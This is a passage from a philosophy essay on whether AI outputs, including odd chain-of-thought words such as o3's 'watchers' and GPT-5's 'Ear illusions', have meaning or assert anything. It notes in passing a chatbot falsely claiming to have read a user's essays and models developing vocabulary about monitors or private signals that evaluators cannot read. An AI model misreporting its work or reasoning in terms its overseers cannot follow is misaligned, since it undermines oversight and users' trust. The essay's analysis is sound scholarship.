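Cappelen and Dever allow that even the purposes of content might differ between people and machines. They suggest that we can then ask what explains the meta-metasemantic facts, and so on without limit. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund doubts that this makes sense. If the facts at each level depend on facts at the next, what a word means depends on an endless chain of facts, and many philosophers think that such chains are impossible.

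Eklund's alternative is a single general theory of how any expression in any possible language gets its meaning. Theories of particular languages follow from it as special cases, as the formula for a pendulum follows from the laws of motion. This seems simpler, and it doesn't weaken the reply to Alex, since the general theory can include the point about what contents are for.

Eklund also finds that "alien content" covers three very different things:

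- *Strange categories.* The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" as true of things that are green and observed before a certain future time, or blue and not observed before then. A language might have predicates so odd that people could never learn them. They would still be predicates, so Eklund doesn't count such a language as alien. The data-mining example is of this sort.
- *Strange parts.* A language might have sentences that are true or false but contain no names, predicates or other familiar kinds of expression.
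- *No truth conditions.* A language might describe the world with something other than sentences that are true or false. The suggestion about GPT-3 is of this sort.

Eklund thinks we should ask whether any supposed example of strange parts or missing truth conditions represents anything at all. It is easy to invent strings of symbols and pair each one with a set of possible situations, but one could do the same with the pebbles on a beach, and that wouldn't make the pebbles describe anything.

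Even if the symbols do represent something, what they represent may not be alien. "Socrates Plato" isn't an English sentence, but a community could adopt the convention that two names side by side mean that their bearers are identical. Such sentences would look bizarre but mean something ordinary. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund gives a more elaborate example from Jorge Luis Borges, who imagined a language with no nouns, whose speakers would say "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned" to mean that the moon rose above the river. Eklund notes that even this language uses familiar linguistic categories.

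The best-understood cases of odd model vocabulary, such as o3's "watchers" and GPT-5's "Redwood", also seem to have meanings that are easy to put into English. This is only weak evidence about the rest, because people can only decode an expression if they can state its meaning, so any words with alien content would be among those nobody had decoded.

Conversely, familiar sentences could have alien content. Eklund considers an argument by the philosopher Gabe Dupre that deep learning systems probably don't process language as people do. If that is right, their sentences might have a different underlying structure from ours. But Eklund points out that a general-purpose learner could learn to use English sentences with the structure they actually have. A different structure is more plausible in a language that AI systems developed on their own.

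Eklund believes that alien languages are possible, mainly because he sees no good reason why they shouldn't be. He defends this view in his book *Alien Structure* (2024), and argues that reality might have features that only an alien language could properly present. In a review of the book, Mahant (2025) quotes its remark that it would be a miracle if every possible language were among the familiar ones. That is a good argument that alien languages are possible, but it gives no reason to think that any particular AI output belongs to one.

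Mahant's main worry is about how anyone could tell whether an AI output has alien content. People can observe only the symbols, and if very strange symbols can have familiar content, familiar symbols can presumably have strange content. Detecting alien content would therefore require a theory of how symbols and contents are related.

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that there are no alien languages in Eklund's sense, because people could borrow whatever they lacked. If angels used "flurg" for something that no human language can express, we could stipulate that "F" refers to whatever the angels refer to by "flurg". Eklund had anticipated this move, which resembles Cappelen and Dever's integration. He replies that "F" would stand for the right thing but would not represent it in the way the angels do. Similarly, someone could use the letter "A" to mean that Socrates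 is wise, but the letter would not represent this fact as an object having a property.

Richardson answers that it could. We might decide that the crossbar of the "A" stands for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise. We might likewise stipulate that F has whatever structure matters in "flurg". Richardson admits that this may be impossible in practice, but sees nothing that rules it out in principle. On this account, an alien language differs from ours in the thinking it requires. People could know that "flurg" means whatever F means, but they might lack the mental resources to hear "flurg" and simply take in its content, as they do with a sentence of their own language.

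If Richardson is right, humans can in a sense *say* anything that an AI system can mean, but this would be little help to someone trying to read the system's output. A person who stipulates that F has the structure of "flurg" doesn't learn what that structure is by doing so, and is in much the same position as someone who introduces "iliadic" without knowing Greek. A safety evaluator could coin a word for whatever "Ear illusions" means in GPT-5's output and still have no idea whether what the model wrote was true.

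### Content without an interpreter

Several theories of content offer the link between symbols and contents that Mahant asks for, without reference to an interpreter. On a *causal* theory, a signal represents what causes it, or what would cause it under the right conditions. On an *informational* theory, it represents what it reliably indicates. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict standard, a signal carries the information that there is a fire only if the probability of a fire, given the signal, is one.

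On a *functional* theory, a signal's meaning depends on how its receivers use it. When a vervet monkey sees a snake, it makes a particular sound, and the monkeys that hear it run for cover. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, explain that on such a theory the sound means "snake" because running for cover has been useful when there were snakes. This holds even if most calls are false alarms.

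These theories clearly imply that the delivery cart's word "vosk" can have a content that nobody is able to state. The cart avoids collisions by slowing down wherever it writes "vosk", but an interpreter cannot state in English anything that those places have in common. On a causal theory, the word represents whatever condition regularly leads the cart to write it. On a functional theory, it represents whatever condition makes slowing down there useful. An interpretivist might add that an ideal interpreter could discover this content from all the facts, and a defender of these theories can agree. They disagree about whether the word has its content *because* an interpreter could assign it.

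### Skyrms's measure

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in his book *Signals* (2010), made the informational approach precise. His models contain a sender, which can observe the world but can only send signals, and a receiver, which sees only the signals but can act. Neither has to be intelligent, since evolution or simple learning can shape what they do. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, sets out how Skyrms defines a signal's content. If the world can be in state $S_1$ or $S_2$, the content of a signal $m$ is the list

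$$\left\langle \log_2 \frac{P(S_1 \mid m)}{P(S_1)},\ \log_2 \frac{P(S_2 \mid m)}{P(S_2)} \right\rangle$$

Each entry compares the probability of a state given the signal with its probability regardless of the signal. The entry is positive if the state is more likely given the signal, negative if it is less likely, and zero if the signal makes no difference.

For example, suppose that a bridge is icy on half of all winter mornings, and that on mornings when a sensor beeps, the probability of ice is 0.9. The ratio for ice is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the ratio for no ice is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The content of the beep is therefore

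$$\langle \log_2 1.8,\ \log_2 0.2 \rangle \approx \langle 0.85,\ -2.32 \rangle$$

To find how much information the beep carries, one averages these entries, weighting each by the probability of its state given the beep:

$$0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times (-2.32) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

A beep that settled the matter would carry one bit. (This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, the measure that Sullivan and Koller use for a model's drift from human language.)

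A signal has what Skyrms calls *propositional* content, the sort a sentence can express, only if it reduces the probability of some state to zero. The content is then that one of the remaining states is the actual one. The beep rules out neither state, so it has informational content but lacks the propositional content that the bridge is icy.

Anyone who knows the frequencies can calculate all this without translating anything, but they also need a list of states. Birch notes in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that supplying this list can be a serious difficulty outside simple models. It is especially serious for alien content, since people would have no description of the states that matter.

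### Is this content too cheap?

An output can have content on Skyrms's definition without being a statement, because the definition gives content to anything that is correlated with anything else. For example, ZAYA1-8B's filter on improbable tokens cut the share of responses flagged for gibberish from 19.9% to 0.1%. If someone thinks the filter is equally likely to be on or off, a flagged response makes it 99.5% likely that the filter is off. The response therefore carries about 0.95 bits of information about the filter, far more than the beep carries about the ice. But the gibberish itself, such as a stray Chinese character in a puzzle about brackets, isn't a statement about the filter or anything else.

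Shea and colleagues also point out that a signal's informational content depends only on the probabilities of the states and on how the sender behaves. The signals would therefore have the same informational content whether the receiver always responded with the best possible action or the worst. Shea and colleagues still treat informational content as one legitimate kind of content, but argue that there is also a richer kind. If someone means only informational content by "content", the claim that a model's garbled text has content is almost trivial.

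Godfrey-Smith has a different objection, that Skyrms's list contains the wrong numbers. A driver needs to know how likely ice is now, not how much its probability has changed. It would therefore be more natural to treat the list of new probabilities, ⟨0.9, 0.1⟩, as the content of the beep. This seems right, but a signal would still need very little to have content.

### Can such a signal be false?

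On one in ten of the mornings when the sensor beeps, the bridge is dry. Skyrms says the beep then carries *misinformation*, because it lowers the probability of the actual state and raises that of another. But a signal can carry misinformation in this sense without being false. Suppose there are three equally likely states and a sender uses one signal for both $S_1$ and $S_2$. When $S_1$ is actual, the signal raises the probability of $S_2$ from a third to a half, so by Skyrms's definition it carries some misinformation. Godfrey-Smith objects that the sender has only been vague. The signal amounts to "$S_1$ or $S_2$", which is true.

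Godfrey-Smith suggests measuring how far a signal's content is from the truth by taking $-\log_2$ of the probability that the signal gives to the actual state. The beep is about 0.15 bits from the truth when the bridge is icy and about 3.32 bits when it is dry. This captures the fact that the beep is much less accurate when the bridge is dry, but it only gives degrees of inaccuracy and doesn't make the beep a false statement.

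Birch proves that on Skyrms's account no signal can have false propositional content. A signal's content excludes a state only if the probability of that state given the signal is zero. Skyrms identifies probabilities with actual frequencies, so a signal never occurs in a state that its content excludes. But the content is false only if the signal does occur in such a state.

Dretske rejected a lower threshold, on which a signal would mean "icy" whenever it makes ice at least 99% likely. One of his reasons was that a signal could then mean each of two things without meaning both. Two claims that are each 99% likely may be only 98% likely to be true together, which is below the threshold.

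Another response is to look at the information a signal has the *function* of carrying. A false signal is then a malfunction, as when a thermometer sticks. Birch replies that animals often send false signals without malfunctioning. For example, a male vervet may give a fake alarm call to keep a rival away, which benefits him.

Birch prefers to ask what a signal *would* indicate if the population were in the nearest stable state in which every state of the world had its own signal. If the sensor would beep in that stable state when, and only when, there was ice, then the beep now means "the bridge is icy", and a beep on a dry morning is false. Birch admits that there is sometimes no fact about which such stable state is nearest. For text like "Ear illusions", it is hard to see how anyone could find out which one is.

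Shea and colleagues' richer notion, *functional content*, handles both problems fairly well. A signal has functional content only if a selection process, such as evolution or learning, keeps the signalling system in equilibrium, and the receiver responds to the signal differently from at least some others. The content is the state of the world in which that response helps explain why the sender and receiver keep behaving as they do. If drivers slow down at the beep, and this prevents accidents on icy mornings and so keeps the sensor in use, the beep means ice, and a beep on a dry morning is false. ZAYA1-8B's stray characters don't mean that the filter is off, because no reader's response to that fact explains why the model writes them.

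This makes content depend on history, which is open to a well-known objection. Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that forms by chance. Swampman has no evolutionary past, so a theory that required one would imply that he thinks about nothing. Eklund takes this to show that such a theory could at best describe how humans and other animals come to have content. The objection also applies to theories based on training history. If a model's weights came about by accident, it could write exactly what a trained model writes, but these theories would imply that its outputs had no content.

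The functional theory does give a usable test for actual models, though. Godfrey-Smith suggests thinking of memory as a message to one's future self, and a chain of thought is similar, since the model reads what it has written as it continues. Reinforcement learning can serve as the process of selection, although training may not stop at an equilibrium. The phrase "ear illusions" would then have functional content if writing it changed how GPT-5 continued, and if that change had helped to earn reward in some particular circumstances and so kept the phrase in use. It would have no functional content if it merely happened to occur in successful attempts. Researchers with access to the model and its training could investigate this even if they couldn't translate the phrase.

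## Whether meaning depends on a speaker's intentions or on a shared language

The string "ear illusions" might help GPT-5 reach an answer without having a literal meaning as English sentences do. Literal meaning seems to come from outside the string. Some philosophers trace it to the intentions of whoever produces the string, and others to the language of a community. The choice rarely matters for human speakers, since a driver who says that the bridge is icy has the relevant intentions and also speaks English. But a language model writes English sentences whether or not it has any intentions, so the two accounts can lead to different conclusions about its sentences.

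### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even a model's most fluent sentences have no literal meaning. They rely on two premises:

- An output has a literal meaning only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, along with related attitudes such as beliefs about what the words mean.
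- Language models cannot have those intentions.

They defend the claim about intentions with cases of ambiguity. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She could be talking about an animal or sports equipment, and which one it is seems to depend on what she has in mind. Suppose she thinks the object is an animal, while everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean the baseball bat. But most people would judge that she said something false, which makes sense only if her word "bat" stood for an animal.

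Many other sentences leave something for the speaker to settle. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If Malik is five, "Malik is quite tall" can be true compared with other boys his age and false compared with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even a perfectly unambiguous sentence would mean nothing without a speaker's intentions, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions determine what the string means within a language, but the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. Speakers can't mean just anything they like, though. A speaker cannot use the sentence to tell a group of Canadians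 about a car if she has no reason to think they will understand her.

The intentions required for meaning needn't be conscious. Suppose Sita has one concept for the animal called a "bat" and another for the sports equipment. If a belief that contains the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she intends to talk about the animal, even if she never thinks about her choice of words.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for denying that models have even such undemanding intentions. Models process tokens, which often don't correspond to words or any other unit of meaning. The token for "bat" has the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training teaches a model which tokens tend to follow which, and developers can train the same kind of network on protein data or brain scans. Because the software draws tokens at random, a model can also give inconsistent answers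 to the same question. Sita can choose between different sentences too, but they would all express the same belief.

### Ersatz meaning

Anyone who accepts this view has to explain why people learn so much from what models write. Suppose an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". The ant hasn't said anything, but Sita may still read the trail as a sentence, in effect pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers supply in this way *ersatz meaning*, and they think model outputs have no other kind.

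For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On this account, there is no fact about whether "bat" in the answer means the animal or the sports equipment. But the reader has good reason to pretend that it means the animal, because she can then learn something from the answer, which would be obviously false if it were about sports equipment.

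It follows that "Paris is the capital of France" and "Ear illusions" are equally meaningless when a model writes them. They differ only in how easily a reader can supply a useful substitute meaning. A reader could pretend that "Ear illusions" is about mishearing things, but she would have no good reason to prefer this reading to others and would learn nothing from it.

This account fits private uses of ordinary words less well. OpenAI's staff worked out that "watchers" in o3's reasoning referred to whatever might be monitoring the model. If the word had only ersatz meaning, the staff merely found a helpful pretence about what it meant. But the model's use of the word followed a pattern before anyone noticed it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the staff discovered what the word *indicates*, as smoke indicates fire, and that this isn't literal meaning. That reply is consistent, but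 it makes the claim that outputs are meaningless less dramatic than it sounds.

The conclusion about unreadable text also depends heavily on the premise that models lack intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a writer's only audience may be her future self. Someone who keeps a diary in her own code arguably means something definite by it, even if nobody else can read it. A model uses its chain of thought as input to later steps, so if GPT-5 had the right intentions, it might mean something by "Ear illusions" that no human could work out.

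### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that words need intentions to have their meanings, even when people use them. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but "Rats belong to the family Felidae" comes out. She has said something false and loses the point. The word "rats" still meant rats, even though she didn't intend to use it.

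Stone and Stojnić think meaning depends on how the speaker's mind selects a word from its store. In standard psychological models of speech, a concept activates several related words, and the mind selects the most active one. This is usually the right word, but sometimes a related word is more active. Each stored word has a history that leads back through other speakers to the occasion when someone coined it. The selected word keeps its established meaning, whatever the speaker wanted to say.

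This account explains Sita's mistake equally well. Her concept of the animal activated the word for the animal, so what she said was false. The bat example therefore can't show that intentions determine meaning. In slips of the tongue, however, what the speaker intends does seem to differ from what the words mean.

Pronouns provide further evidence. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence compares two things that people did to Stanley. In another example, Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships *her*. People hear a mistake, as if the speaker had used "her" for Reagan. If listeners were only guessing what the speaker intended, they would take "her" to be Thatcher and notice nothing wrong. Stone and Stojnić conclude that rules of the language connect the pronoun to Reagan.

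They call meaning a low bar because a sentence can have its ordinary meaning even if its producer has no mind. ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essays when it hadn't retrieved them. We can call this false only if we take the sentence to have its ordinary English meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can call it false only within a pretence.

Slips don't completely refute the intentionalists. The quiz contestant still meant to speak English and to answer the question. Her slip shows that a word can have its meaning without a matching intention, but not that it could have a meaning if its producer had never intended anything. To argue that it could, Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program. The program's outputs count as chess moves because they fit the rules, although the program doesn't intend to follow them. This seems right about chess,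 and it is not obvious why language should be different.

### Whether models can tell the two bats apart

The reasons for denying that models have the relevant intentions are also weaker than they look. A token starts with the same code everywhere, but Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a *transformer*, the type of network behind modern language models, then adjusts the representation of each word based on the words around it. "Bank" gets a different representation in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. Stone and Stojnić describe how training produces this. A model can more easily predict the words near "racket" if it separates the occurrences near "tennis" from those near "din". So a model has internal states that distinguish the two senses of a word like "bat", and these states affect what it writes.

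Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe training as prediction from start to finish, which leaves out reinforcement learning on whether an answer is correct.

A better argument is that a pattern can fit many interpretations. An electrical circuit can switch on exactly when both of its inputs are on, which matches the logical word "and", without representing anything. Similarly, a model's two states for "bat" might represent flying mammals and sports equipment, or only the words that tend to appear near "bat" in text. Finding two distinct states doesn't settle which, because that depends on what it takes for a state to be about something and on when a system can be credited with beliefs.

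### Meaning inherited from human text

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether language models' outputs might get their meaning in a similar way to photocopies, which have meaning even though photocopiers intend nothing. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the name on the copy still refers to the poet. The name has this derived meaning because a causal chain connects it to the name the biographer wrote.

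Language models write new sentences, which aren't copies of any original. Lederman and Mahowald use two simpler programs to examine how such sentences could have meaning. One program draws single words at random from a collection of human texts. Each word keeps its meaning, as a photocopied word does, but the string as a whole means nothing, even if it happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The other program takes a real sentence and swaps the name in it for another name. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which perhaps nobody had thought before. This sentence is false, so it must mean something. The swapping program, unlike the random one, reliably preserves the structure that binds the words into a sentence.

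Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve *intelligibility*. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. A grammatical string can still be unintelligible, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is. A model trained on intelligible text mostly writes intelligible text, while one trained on gibberish would write gibberish. So a model's new sentence can inherit the meanings of its words from human uses of them, and its unity from the intelligibility of the training text.

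### A dilemma about intelligibility

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, because a copier preserves what an author meant. They deny that models do anything similar, and they object that the definition of intelligibility can be taken in two ways:

- Perhaps a reader can understand a string without sharing an interpretation with its producer. Then intelligibility is cheap, because readers can understand any string in line with the conventions of some possible language. It gives model outputs only ersatz meaning.
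- Perhaps understanding does require a shared interpretation. Then model outputs are not intelligible, because a model has no interpretation for the reader to share.

The best reply is to choose the first option and deny that it leaves only ersatz meaning. Lederman and Mahowald define intelligibility by the conventions of English, not those of an invented language. They also deny that intelligibility is enough for meaning. Wind could carve an intelligible sentence in the sand, and it would mean nothing. A model's sentence, unlike the wind's, is causally connected to sentences that people meant. The photocopier example shows that a producer with no interpretation of its own can still produce meaningful sentences, so it needn't share an interpretation with anyone.

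Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its members happened to produce the same texts as we do, a model trained on their texts would be identical to a model trained on ours and would write the same things. They conclude that a model responds to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility.

This proves too much, because a photocopier would also work the same way in that community. Its copies would have English* meanings because the originals did, and on the derived view the model's outputs get their meanings the same way. The example changes what the training text means, but the text remains intelligible to the people who wrote it, so the example doesn't test whether a model is sensitive to intelligibility.

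A more serious worry is that a process can change a text so much that its meaning is lost. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that someone who copies out Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* carelessly enough may end up with a text that no longer means what she meant. A model changes its sources far more than any copyist does. Ordinary output is still so easy to use that it would be odd to deny that it has a meaning, but this is a real worry for the stranger parts of GPT-5's reasoning.

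### Names that no one has used before

New names are also a problem for the view that a model's words derive their meaning from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and state some facts about their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited this reference from the training text if nobody there used that name for him.

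The relevant human intentions might instead come from another source, such as the feedback that people give during training, the developers' plans, the user's prompt or the reader's interpretation. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that any of these explains every case. For example, if a random process happened to produce the prompt, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. Readers' interpretations explain more cases, but they also give meaning to too many things. If frogs evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights before rainy days, English speakers could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English. The problem would disappear if GPT-4 itself intended to refer to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

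Stone and Stojnić explain the case without intentions. If a friend played the same game and wrote the same text, but had misremembered his French history and was thinking of the politician Paul Barras, the text would still be about Robespierre, because he is the one who fits it. This seems the better explanation, but it works only because the rest of the text is in plain English and identifies the man. When a model starts to use a word in a new way and never explains it, as may have happened with "illusions", readers have no such description to go by.

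### Words with a history

According to *semantic externalism*, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give an example adapted from Mandelkern and Linzen. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. Yet when she repeats the claim, she is talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can likewise refer to Peano without any contact with him, because the words in its training text already had a history of meaningful use.

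Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. Saul Kripke, whose account of names inspired much of this work, made the same point by noting that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, his use of it would not refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that nobody has shown that models can't have one. Stone and Stojnić think the aardvark's name is a new word with the same spelling.

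Grindrod argues that the debate has concentrated too much on what is inside the model. A theory of *mental* content may well exclude language models, but words belong to a system that existed before any particular speaker. He gives two examples of theories that take this seriously:

- The philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished the *producers* of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly, from its *consumers*, who pick up the name and the information that goes with it. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Language models could be consumers of every name they use. (Evans himself still required an intention to take part in the practice, which Grindrod drops.)
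- The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers. A particular occurrence has the word's meaning if this usefulness helps to explain why it occurred. It doesn't help to explain the ant's trail, but it does help to explain a model's output, because the training text reflects what people use words for.

Grindrod accepts that ambiguity remains an unresolved problem for such views. One proposal is that later parts of a conversation can settle which meaning a word had.

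In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever want to free externalism from human peculiarities. A credit-scoring system has no intention to use a term as its programmers do, but the programmers trained it on old cases they had labeled as high or low risk and scored it by how well it matched the labels. On their account, this training connects the system's output to the property of being high risk, much as a christening connects a name to a baby. But if a programmer wrongly labels three safe borrowers as high risk, it is unclear whether the output means "high risk" or "high risk or one of those three people". Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the theory of meaning that gives interpreters the most knowledge.

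They suggest that a system uses a name to refer to the main source of the information it associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the main source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer, so a model that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. A defender can reply that the model processes the name differently in different contexts, but would have to explain how the context picks out the right man.

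Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that a word's history only partly explains its meaning. History explains the meaning of names well, but color words may get their meaning from how a model organizes its representations. Researchers have matched words across two languages by comparing such representations, without a dictionary. If this kind of structure is enough for meaning, a strange word might have a meaning because of its place among the model's representations, even if no community had ever used it that way.

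### Truthfulness and trust

These views all assume that the community has a language in the first place. David Lewis explains what this involves in *Languages and Language* (1975). He defines a language $L$ abstractly, as a function that pairs strings with the conditions under which they are true. There are infinitely many such functions. A community uses a particular one if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in it:

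- To be *truthful* in $L$ is to try not to utter any sentence of $L$ unless it is true in $L$.
- To be *trusting* in $L$ is to take others to be truthful in $L$, and so to tend to believe what they say.

A *convention*, such as driving on the left, is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, although another would have worked as well if everyone had followed that instead. People must also know this about one another. English speakers could have used "icy" for dry bridges, but each expects the others to use it for icy ones and so has a good reason to do the same.

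Lewis's account still relies on minds to explain meaning, because trying, expecting and believing are things that minds do. But these can be the minds of the community, and need not include a mind behind each sentence. Stone and Stojnić accept that a chatbot would have to coordinate with others intentionally to take part in a convention. But they think its output has meaning as long as it accords with a convention that people already have.

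### Strings with nothing to inherit

A shared language gives a string only the meaning that its conventions provide, which is often little for the strange outputs. The Chinese character for "falcon" in ZAYA1-8B's reasoning may mean "falcon", just as a randomly drawn word keeps its meaning in Lederman and Mahowald's simple program. But the passage contains no statement about a falcon, because the process that put the character there was not sensitive to whether the result would be intelligible. Stone and Stojnić allow that a faulty output may not contain the word it appears to contain, or any word at all.

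"Ear illusions" is less clear. An English speaker could take it to mean auditory illusions, by analogy with "optical illusions", but even then it is only a fragment and doesn't state anything. It is also doubtful whether GPT-5's use of the phrase still depends on how English speakers use these words. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not the chain of thought is intelligible. If "illusions" persists only because it happened to appear in successful attempts, its usefulness to English speakers no longer explains why it appears, and Millikan's condition is not met.

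Words like "watchers" raise the opposite problem, since they have an English meaning that may be the wrong one. Perhaps o3 uses the ordinary word loosely, or perhaps training has in effect produced a new word with the same spelling, as with the aardvark. English conventions determine the meaning only in the first case.

The theory in *Making AI Intelligible* doesn't obviously help with new uses either. Training that scores only final answers might connect those answers to the world without connecting a new word in the reasoning to anything.

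At the extreme, a model might write a string of invented symbols that no one has used before and that therefore has no public meaning. A string can be hard to understand and still have a public meaning, as with a computer-checked proof that no human can follow but whose meaning is fixed by public formal rules. If a model compressed an English message into the invented symbols, they would at least be connected to that message. Otherwise, they would have a literal meaning only if the model intended one or a group of models had conventions for using them, though they could still have a function, or even content that humans cannot express.

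### Whether models could have conventions of their own

Cappelen and Dever remark that AI systems might interpret one another by principles that suit their own interests. Suppose developers train two coding agents together, and the agents begin to write "zib" beside files that are unsafe to edit. Each agent then leaves alone the files the other has marked. "Zib" looks very much like a word, even though it belongs to no human language.

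For Lewis, this use of "zib" would be a convention only if each agent used the word this way because it expected the other to do so. Researchers could test for something close to this by giving one agent a new partner that writes "zib" beside safe files. If the agent soon changed how it used and understood the word, it would be adapting to its partner, as people do when they move to a country that drives on the other side. If it didn't change, "zib" would be only a habit that both agents had learned in training. Even if the agent did adapt, its use of "zib" would be a convention in Lewis's full sense only if it had beliefs and preferences.

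Millikan's account requires only that the agents keep reproducing "zib" because doing so helps both writer and reader. This seems a reasonable standard for signals between machines, and ordinary training could produce a signal that meets it.

However, models can share an odd usage without having a convention. A thousand copies of GPT-5 may all write "illusions" in the same strange places simply because they have the same weights. Sullivan and Koller's experiments with sibling models don't settle whether such usage is conventional. Reinforcement learning made some siblings harder for one another to follow, which suggests separate habits more than a common code. But the siblings were trained separately and didn't need to communicate with one another, so there was no reason for a convention to develop.

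### What would settle the dispute

Even for people, slips of the tongue make it hard to believe that every meaningful word needs a matching intention, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye would do better to require only a general intention to speak the language. Sleep talking is the clearest test of this weaker claim, because a sleeper can produce fluent sentences without intending to speak. A woman who says "The bridge is icy" in her sleep isn't telling anyone anything, but it is natural to say that the sentence still means that the bridge is icy. If so, the weaker claim is also false. An intentionalist could reply that the sentence has this meaning only because she learned English while awake, but models also learned their words from people who meant something by them.

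The remaining questions are about models, and experiments could address some of them. Researchers with access to GPT-5 could compare its internal state at "illusions" in "Ear illusions" with its state at the same word in ordinary sentences. They could also follow the word through training, as OpenAI did with o3's vocabulary, to see whether the strange use grew out of the ordinary one. If the states were similar and the change gradual, the English meaning would be a sensible place for an interpreter to start. If the states were quite different, "illusions" would more likely be a new word with the same spelling, or not a word at all, and its history in English would be little help in working out what it means there.

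## What an output must be to count as an assertion

Even if researchers worked out what "Ear illusions" means in GPT-5's reasoning, they wouldn't yet know whether the model was asserting it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) gives the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is true and clear, but the speaker isn't telling anyone what the capital is. Someone who reads a sentence aloud from a worksheet, or says it on stage, needn't be asserting it either.

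Supposing something is also different from asserting it. A speaker who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. The words lack what Frege called *assertoric force*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*. Force is separate from content, since people can affirm, deny, doubt or ask about the same thing.

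### Four kinds of theory

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever sort theories of assertion into four families, which define assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. To compare them, suppose an engineer asks a coding model whether she can safely delete a database table, and its whole reply is "Ear illusions". With present methods, no one can work out what this means.

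The best-known of the theories that define assertion by a rule is the philosopher Timothy Williamson's, on which assertion is the speech act governed by the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. Rival theories replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief. A speaker who breaks the rule still makes an assertion, though an improper one, so the model's reply could be an assertion even if the model knew nothing about the table. But nobody can tell whether the reply breaks the rule, because nobody can say what the model would have to know. It is doubtful that a social rule can govern an utterance if nobody can apply the rule to it.

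*Effects.* In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's model of conversation, an assertion that the hearers accept adds its content to the common ground, which is what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. (Suppositions do this too, so it can't be the whole definition of assertion.) "Ear illusions" gives the engineer nothing to add to the common ground. That doesn't settle whether it is an assertion, because an assertion can fail to reach its audience. If Bill says that the station is closed, not noticing that Lisa has left the room, he has arguably still asserted it, though he hasn't told her. But Lisa would have understood Bill if she had stayed, while the engineer has the model's reply in front of her and still cannot understand it.

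One family of theories defines assertion by its causes, the beliefs or intentions that lead to an utterance. On a definition derived from the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker who asserts something intends the hearer to believe it, to recognize this intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. This family is the most favorable to unreadable assertions. If the model had these intentions and wrongly expected the engineer to understand, its reply would count as an assertion. If it knew that she couldn't understand, it could hardly intend her to recognize its intention.

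According to the philosopher John MacFarlane, someone who asserts a claim commits to withdrawing it if it turns out to be untrue. Nobody can show that the reply "Ear illusions" is untrue, so this commitment would have no practical force. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, adds that the speaker must take on the commitment by explicitly presenting a proposition as true. The reply doesn't explicitly present one to any of its readers. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker is stricter still, holding that an utterance is an assertion only if its content and force are fully determinate to the hearer. Several philosophers have objected to this condition, and it does seem to exclude a lot of ordinary vague talk, but "Ear illusions" would fail much weaker versions of it.

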